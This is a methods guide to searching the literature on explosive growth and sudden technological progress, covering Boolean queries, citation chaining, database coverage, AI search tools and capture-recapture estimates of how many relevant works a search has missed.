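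No JEL code covers explosive growth or AI as a subject, so codes work best combined with search words. Searching for "explosive" within O4, for example, removes the chemistry papers without a list of exclusions. Anyone can browse economics papers by code in RePEc's *Research classified by Journal of Economic Literature (JEL) codes*. The codes are less helpful for management research and the history of technology, since many journals in those fields don't use them.

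Library catalogue headings often combine topics that a searcher wants to separate. UAH's *Technological innovations*, a catalogue page from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, reproduces the Library of Congress entry for that heading. The entry lists "technological breakthroughs" and "technological change" as other names for the same subject, so a search under the heading doesn't separate sudden leaps from slow improvement. Works on original devices belong under "Inventions".

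The heading "Technological innovations" is more useful when it follows the name of a technology. For example, a searcher could look for histories of the jet engine under "Airplanes -- Motors -- Technological innovations". The UN Digital Library's entry for "Technological Innovations" lists technological change as a related term rather than a synonym, so a searcher there should try both.

### Building a query in stages

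We can judge a search by its recall, the share of all relevant works it finds, and its precision, the share of its results that are relevant. Adding synonyms usually raises recall and lowers precision, while adding conditions does the reverse.

Suppose we want to know whether technological progress or economic growth has ever jumped or kept accelerating. This question contains two concepts, what changes and how it changes. We can test possible search words by hand on the main titles of the ten landmark works.

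| Work | Title | Words for what changes | Words for sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer | Population Growth and Technological Change | growth, technological | none |
| Roodman | … long-term changes in the growth rate of the global economy | growth | none |
| Galor and Weil | Population, Technology, and Growth | technology, growth | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Explosive Growth from AI Automation | growth | explosive |
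| Tushman and Anderson | Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments | technological | discontinuities |
| AI Impacts | Discontinuous progress investigation | progress | discontinuous |
| Mokyr | Punctuated Equilibria and Technological Progress | technological, progress | punctuated |
| David and Wright | General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity | technologies, productivity | surges |
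| Ansoff | Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals | none | surprise |
| National Research Council | Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies | technologies | disruptive |

A search can start with the phrase "explosive growth", which finds one of the ten titles. Other useful phrases are "hyperbolic growth", "growth regime", "take-off", "technological discontinuity", "radical innovation", "macroinvention", "general-purpose technology", "wild card" and "technological surprise", joined with OR so that any one of them is enough. If the database matches phrases exactly, the longer list still finds only one title, because two other titles use plurals of these phrases. Many databases accept an asterisk for any ending, so `"technological discontinuit*"` and `"general purpose technolog*"` raise the total to three.

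**Split the phrases into concepts.** Single words are more flexible than phrases, so we can put the synonyms for each concept in brackets and join the two groups with AND:

```
(technolog* OR innovation* OR growth OR productivity OR progress)
AND
(explosi* OR hyperbolic OR discontinu* OR disrupti* OR radical
 OR punctuated OR surge* OR surprise* OR singularit* OR "take-off")
```

The first group alone finds nine titles, but it would also return a large part of economics. The second alone finds seven. Requiring a word from each group finds six. This excludes Ansoff, whose title has no word for technology, and the three works on long-run growth, whose titles have no word for suddenness.

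Searching abstracts as well as titles would recover some of these. Roodman's abstract mentions an "explosion" of world output and "accelerating growth", so the query finds his paper. A search for "explosive growth" or "hyperbolic growth" would still miss it, because neither phrase appears in its title, abstract or keywords.

**Add separate searches for what is missing.** Two short searches, joined to the main one with OR, find the other four titles:

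```
growth AND (population OR "long-term" OR "long-run")
       AND (technolog* OR world OR global)

"strategic surprise" OR "technological surprise" OR "wild card*"
```

The last condition in the search for long-run growth is meant to exclude studies of fish and bacteria, whose populations also grow. All ten titles now appear.

**Exclude false senses.** In statistics, a regression discontinuity study compares people just above and just below a cut-off, such as the pass mark in an exam. In chemistry, "explosive" usually refers to a substance. We can remove many of these papers with

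```
NOT ("regression discontinuity" OR detonat*)
```

This doesn't remove any of the ten titles, but broader exclusions can remove relevant work. Excluding "explosives" would remove AI Impacts' study of nuclear weapons, which were one of the largest jumps it found. Excluding "combustion" from a full-text search would remove Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which uses the word for one of its scenarios. Excluding a specific phrase such as "regression discontinuity" is therefore safer than excluding a single word, and excluding a subject code is often safer still.

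We can measure precision by reading the first 50 results with and without the exclusions, since a list of known titles isn't enough to measure it. If 10 results are relevant without the exclusions and 20 with them, precision has risen from 20% to 40%. We should also check whether the exclusions have removed any relevant results.

We added searches until the query found all ten landmark works, so finding them doesn't show much about how well it works. A fairer test uses six works that did not shape the query: the other three that Nagy and colleagues recommended, and three from innovation studies (Dosi's "Technological Paradigms and Technological Trajectories", Levinthal's "The Slow Pace of Rapid Technological Change" and Sood and Tellis's "Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation"). The query finds only one of the six titles.

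| Work | Found? | Change that would find it | Unwanted results it would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sood and Tellis | Yes | None needed | None |
| Levinthal | No | Add "rapid" to the words for sudden change | Fast-growing tumours and start-ups |
| Dosi | No | Add "paradigm" to the same group | Computing and teaching methods |
| Meyer and Vallee | No | Drop the condition about technology or the world | Fish, bacteria and children |
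| Johansen and Sornette | No | Add "economic" to the words for what changes | Radical political economics |
| Bettencourt and colleagues | No | Add "scaling" to the words for sudden change | Studies of body size in animals |

Six titles are too few to estimate recall precisely, and searching abstracts would probably find more. But the difference between ten out of ten and one out of six shows how easily someone can tailor a query to works they already know. Adding "rapid" seems worthwhile, because a subject code can remove most of the papers about tumours. Adding "scaling" is harder to justify for one paper about cities, which a reader could find more easily in Nagy and colleagues' references.

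## Following citations, using AI search tools and knowing when to stop

Even a carefully tested query misses works that use different terms. Citation chaining can find them by going backward through the references of a known work and forward to later works that cite it. An economist who builds on Kremer will normally cite him, whatever she calls fast growth, so a reader who has found one of the two works can find the other without guessing a search term.

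Greenhalgh and Peacock (2005), in *Effectiveness and efficiency of search methods in systematic reviews of complex evidence*, measured how much this adds. They traced the origin of all 495 sources in a review of how new ways of organising services spread through healthcare. The subject resembles sudden technological progress in one important way, because the research was scattered over 13 traditions. The team searched 15 databases and went through 32 journals by hand, but this planned search produced only 30% of the sources. Following citations produced 51%, and personal knowledge and contacts 24%. (The shares add up to 105%, presumably because some sources turned up in more than one way.)

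Hirt, Nordhausen and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance on terminology, application, and reporting of citation searching*, split the 51% into backward and forward chaining.

| Method | Share of sources | Search time per useful source |
|---|---|---|
| Searching databases | 25% | 40 minutes |
| Going through journals by hand | 5% | 9 hours |
| Following references backward | 44% | Unknown, because the team did it while reading |
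| Following citations forward | 7% | 15 minutes |
| Personal knowledge and contacts | 24% | Very little |

Forward chaining contributed few sources, but they were recent and often important. They included five systematic reviews (reviews that use a planned method to try to find all the research on a question), three of which the team found in no other way. The team also found a major review by luck, when someone who didn't know about the project handed it to a team member in a coffee queue.

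For reviews of medical treatments, by contrast, four databases hold most of the good trials, and one study found that searching 26 more added only 2.4%. A trial of a named drug is easy to find because everybody uses the drug's name.

The audit covers a single review and counts the sources the team used, not those it missed. A newcomer also knows fewer people than six established researchers, so the 24% from personal knowledge would be hard to match. The best mix of methods depends on the topic. When Hirt and colleagues reviewed the research on citation searching itself, databases supplied 52% of the studies, backward chaining 28% and forward chaining 12%.

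### How to follow a chain

Software engineers call citation chaining "snowballing". Wohlin (2014), in *Guidelines for Snowballing in Systematic Literature Studies*, describes a procedure that anyone can repeat:

1. Choose starting works by different authors, from different years and publishers. If several research communities may have studied the question, include works from each.
2. Go through the references of each starting work. Judge a reference by its title, authors and place of publication, then by what the citing author says about it, and only then find the work itself.
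3. Look up later works that cite each starting work, for example in Google Scholar, and judge them in the same way.
4. Decide whether a new work is relevant before following its citations. Otherwise one mistake can bring in a whole branch of irrelevant papers.
5. Repeat the process with the newly included works until a round adds nothing. Then ask the most active authors what is missing.

Wohlin tested the procedure on a narrow question about estimating the cost of software projects, which two other teams had already reviewed using databases.

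| Round | Candidates examined | Works included |
|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 13 | 3 |
| First | 25 | 7 |
| Second | 223 | 1 |
| Third | 33 | 0 |

He ended up with the same papers as the earlier reviews, 11 out of 294 candidates. He found almost all of them early, and the earlier reviewers thought the only paper from the second round shouldn't have been included. He also noted that a stricter reader of titles would have missed five of the 11.

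The test was easy because Wohlin had read the earlier review and roughly remembered how many papers to expect. The papers also cited each other so densely that any one of them would have led to the rest, which we can't expect of a subject spread over ten fields.

Hirt and colleagues drew up their guidance with a panel of 27 experts. They recommend citation searching especially for topics with unclear concepts, inconsistent terms, or words that unrelated fields also use. Research on sudden technological progress has all of these problems. But Hirt and colleagues advise against relying on citations alone when the aim is to find everything. Most researchers who tried to reproduce published reviews using only citations missed some of the literature.

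Wohlin was more optimistic and thought snowballing could replace a database search as the first step. But he found his own starting works with a keyword search and preferred to combine methods, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks.

The experts also suggest using two citation indexes, because each will miss some links, and removing duplicates before reading anything. They advise recording the starting works, the direction and date of each search, the indexes used and the reason for stopping. Even professional reviewers rarely record all this. *Conduct and reporting of citation searching in Cochrane systematic reviews* examined *Cochrane* reviews, which assess medical treatments and have a strong reputation for thoroughness, and found a complete description of the search in only one of the 172 that chained backward and one of the 18 that chained forward.

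### A chain from economic history to AI

Roodman's 2020 paper is a good place to start because its section on previous research explains why each source matters. Its references lead to von Foerster and his co-authors, Kremer, and Hanson's paper on growth modes, as well as works that a keyword search can easily miss. One of these is Ronald Lee's 1988 model of population and technology, which Roodman identifies as the basis of Kremer's. Lee's title contains the phrase "accelerating stage", so a title search for "explosive growth" or "hyperbolic growth" would not find it.

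The same reference list includes several works on AI, including Hanson's paper on economic growth with machine intelligence, Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI as a global risk, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A reader who started with economic history would therefore reach both sides of the FOOM debate in one step.

Following citations forward from Hanson's AI paper leads to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023). The review uses his argument that rising wages will eventually make it profitable to build machines that can do all work, if such machines are possible at any cost. It also follows him in modelling land as a limit on growth. Its references lead back to Sandberg's overview of singularity models. Citations also lead forward from Roodman to Davidson's 2021 report, and then to Erdil and Besiroglu.

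The chain also shows why a searcher should match works by title as well as date. Trammell and Korinek date Sandberg's overview to 2013, but the original version is from 2010. Hanson wrote his growth-mode paper in 1998 and revised it in 2000. Software that compares only authors and years would count each as two works.

### A second chain that does not join the first

Tushman and Anderson's 1986 study of cement, airlines and minicomputers is a natural starting point for innovation studies. Following its citations forward leads to their 1990 article on dominant designs, Henderson and Clark on architectural innovation, Christensen on disk drives, and Rothaermel and Hill on the assets that help established companies survive.

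Roodman cites none of these works, nor the 1986 study. His references cover growth theory, population history and the mathematics of finance, but include none of the main studies of how a new design changes an industry, so his paper doesn't link the two citation chains.

Some of the many later works that cite Tushman and Anderson may also discuss hyperbolic growth. A reader could check by using Google Scholar to search within those works for "Kremer" or "hyperbolic growth". Any result might connect the two lines of research, though it might mention both only in passing.

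The citation chains do share a distant source, Joseph Schumpeter's idea of creative destruction. It influenced innovation scholars and inspired a 1992 growth model by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt that Roodman cites. But a shared source helps a searcher only if few other works cite it, and so many cite Schumpeter that following his citations forward would return much of the economics of innovation.

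A searcher who starts in only one field can therefore do everything correctly and still miss another field entirely. Wohlin suggests a new keyword search if the number of relevant works doesn't fall much from round to round, because this may indicate a missed group. But a falling number doesn't show that every field has been found. A chain that starts from Kremer will run out of new works once it has covered the growth literature, even if it never reaches innovation studies. The safest approach is to start with at least one landmark work from each field.

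### What separate literatures can hide

If a search misses a field, it may miss a conclusion as well as some papers. In "Undiscovered Public Knowledge" (1986), the information scientist Don Swanson argued that two published findings may together imply something nobody has noticed, because the people who know one finding don't read about the other.

Swanson's best-known example came from medicine. Some papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. Others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, often have unusually viscous blood and platelets that clump easily. The two groups of papers were barely connected by citations. Swanson put them together and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that it delayed attacks in patients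 with the primary form, but not in those whose symptoms came from another disease.

Research on technological progress has gaps where connecting separate literatures might help. For example, Ord showed that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if successive rounds of improvement get shorter fast enough. Innovation scholars have dated successive technological discontinuities in industries such as cement and glass. Someone who knew both literatures could check whether the intervals between discontinuities became shorter as these industries aged. These intervals are not the same as the lengths of Ord's rounds, and human industries may be a poor guide to AI, but the check would let us compare his theorem with some historical data.

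Combining two unconnected literatures usually yields nothing useful, and a hundred topics form 4,950 pairs, so checking every pair would waste a lot of time. Swanson's method works best when the two literatures share something specific, such as blood viscosity or the time between improvements. Even then, it produces a hypothesis that somebody still has to test.

### Books and working papers in citation databases

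Following citations can also fail when a database leaves out one of the works in the chain. Of the roughly 120 entries in Roodman's reference list, almost 40 are books or book chapters, and about ten are working papers, theses or other unpublished texts, including both of Hanson's papers. A reader whose database covered only journals would find Kremer but miss the connection from Hanson to Trammell and Korinek.

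The four best-known databases differ mainly in whether they select what to include.

| Database | Access | Books | Working papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | Free | Very many | Very many, including files on authors' own websites |
| OpenAlex | Free, and anyone can download the data | Many, but often with missing references | Many from repositories, fewer from personal websites |
| Scopus | Subscription | A selection | Few in the main search |
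| Web of Science | Subscription | A selection, in a separate index that some libraries don't buy | Few in the main collection, with a separate index for preprints |

In 2021, Alberto Martín-Martín and colleagues compared several databases using about three million citations to highly cited English-language documents from 2006. Google Scholar found 88% of the citations, Microsoft Academic 60%, Scopus 57% and Web of Science 52%. OpenAlex, which didn't exist yet, has since taken over much of Microsoft Academic's data. In an earlier comparison by the same group, around half or more of the citations that only Google Scholar found came from theses, books, conference papers and unpublished work.

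Google Scholar is the best place to start a forward search on this subject, although it doesn't publish a list of what it covers, often lists the same work several times, and shows at most 1,000 results per search. OpenAlex is a useful second source because a reader can download its results and remove duplicates automatically. Web of Science also helps because its cited reference search can find journal articles that cite a book or manuscript even when the database has no record of the cited work.

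Hirt and colleagues warn that a single index will usually miss some of a paper's references, especially to websites and reports. Some references appear only in the original document, so when a work is central to the question, it's worth reading its reference list.

### How well AI search tools find research

AI search tools let people describe a subject instead of guessing its vocabulary. A reader can ask Elicit, one such tool, whether technologies have ever improved much faster than their past trend. Elicit searches Semantic Scholar, a free database of academic papers, then screens the records for relevance and provides an explanation.

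*Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (2025) tested Elicit against four completed reviews by having it look for studies that met each review's criteria, then comparing its results with the studies in the review. Elicit's average recall was about 40%, compared with about 95% for the original searches. Its average precision was about 42%, compared with about 8% for the original searches.

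For a topic with 50 relevant works, Elicit would return about 48 records at these rates, 20 of them relevant. The ordinary search would find about 47 of the 50, but someone would have to go through about 600 records. Elicit's results would be excellent for an afternoon's reading, but they would miss too many works to support a claim that nobody has studied something.

In all four reviews, Elicit also found eligible studies that the original reviews had missed. The researchers therefore recommended it for preliminary searches and for finding works to start from, but not as a replacement for ordinary searching. These were evidence reviews with explicit criteria, so the averages may not hold for a subject whose main works include history books and old manuscripts. AI tools are also changing quickly, so a test from 2025 may underestimate current ones.

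A 2026 review, *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, illustrates how much checking remains after an AI search. Researchers asked Elicit for studies of young people that used a particular framework. It ranked 5,000 records, put forward 20 for closer screening and proposed three for use. It couldn't access the full text of ten of the 20. A researcher judged six of those ten worth retrieving, but none met all the criteria for direct evidence. The example shows that a tool may be assessing a paper from its abstract alone. It doesn't measure recall, because nobody knows how many suitable studies Elicit failed to rank highly.

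Chatbots that answer from memory can invent references. In 2025, Jake Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write six short literature reviews on mental health. Of the 176 references it gave, 35 (about 20%) didn't exist, and almost half of the real ones contained errors. The share of invented references rose from 6% for depression to nearly 30% for two less-studied disorders.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about today's best models, which can also search the web. The difference between topics is more relevant here, because the literature on explosive growth is much smaller than the literature on depression. A tool that retrieves records from a database is less likely to invent a paper, but it can still describe a real one wrongly.

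### Checking what a tool returns

A searcher can check a result in the following order, which removes the worst errors first:

1. **Find the work somewhere else.** Look up the exact title on the publisher's website, in a library catalogue or on the author's own page. A second chatbot's answer doesn't count, because it may repeat the same mistake.
2. **Compare the details.** An invented reference often combines real authors with a plausible title. But a wrong year alone proves little, since people make such mistakes too. Roodman's paper dates an article by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo to 1973 in the text and 1993 in the reference list.
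3. **Identify the version.** A tool might report that Hanson expected the economy to double every few days, or every couple of weeks. Different versions of his growth-mode paper support each statement.
4. **Read the passage behind the claim.** Search the full text for the relevant number or phrase and read the surrounding pages. An abstract often leaves out the conditions under which a result holds.
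5. **Check whose view it is.** Hanson's post "AI Go Foom" begins by restating Yudkowsky's argument. A careless summary could present Hanson as a supporter of the idea he was criticising.
6. **Look for replies.** Follow citations forward to find corrections and criticism. Someone who stopped at the 2023 article on the declining disruptiveness of papers and patents would miss several later arguments that the decline was partly an artefact.

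This takes time, so it makes sense to apply the first step to every work and the remaining steps only to works that will support a claim.

A reader can also test the tool on the subject itself by describing the question without naming any authors, then counting how many known landmark works it returns. If it finds three out of ten, its failure to find work in a field is very weak evidence that none exists. Finding all ten is encouraging but not conclusive, because landmark works are easier to find than obscure ones.

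### Estimating how much is missing

You can't prove that a search has found everything, but you can roughly estimate what is missing by comparing the results of two independent searches. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch another group later and see how many have marks.

Suppose a database search finds 40 relevant works, and a separate citation search finds 30, of which 20 are also in the first set. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different works. The database search found 20 of the 30 works in the citation search, or two-thirds. If those 30 are typical of the whole literature, the database search also found two-thirds of all relevant works. Its 40 works are then two-thirds of the total, which must be 60:

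estimated total = (40 × 30)/20 = 60

About 10 works are therefore still missing. The estimate is rough even if its assumptions hold, because chance affects how many works the two searches share. With numbers this small, the total could plausibly be from 50 to 70.

The more serious problem is that both searches can miss the same works. Suppose there are another 25 relevant history books that neither search could find, because the database leaves out books and no paper in the chain cites them. The real total is 85, but the two searches still find 40 and 30 works with 20 in common, so the formula still gives 60. The searcher believes the two searches found 83% of the literature (50 of 60 works), when they found only 59% (50 of 85).

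The estimate can also be too low even when every work can be found. Suppose there are 100 relevant works, half of them famous and half obscure, and two searches each find 80% of the famous ones and 20% of the obscure ones. Each search finds 50 works. On average they share 34, so together they find 66. The formula gives a total of about 74, which implies that only eight works are missing, but 34 are. Because both searches favour famous works, their results overlap more than they would if every work were equally easy to find.

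The estimate will be too low if the citation search starts from works found by the database search. Those works will appear in both sets although only the database search found them, which makes the overlap too large. The citation search therefore needs its own starting works. The estimate will be too high if one search covers economics and the other covers management. They may share only three works, and the formula would then give a total of 400. It is more sensible to make a separate estimate for each field.

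Blind spots usually make the estimate of missing works too low, so a low estimate isn't enough reason to stop. If the estimate is high, another round is worthwhile. If it is low, the next step should be a different kind of search, such as asking a historian or browsing a library shelf. A relevant work found this way may reveal a gap that both earlier searches shared, and its references are a good place to start the next chain of citations.

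How thorough a search should be depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to understand the main arguments about explosive growth can stop when new works in each field mostly repeat familiar ones. Claiming that no economist has modelled a particular mechanism requires a much more thorough search, because one overlooked paper could prove the claim wrong.
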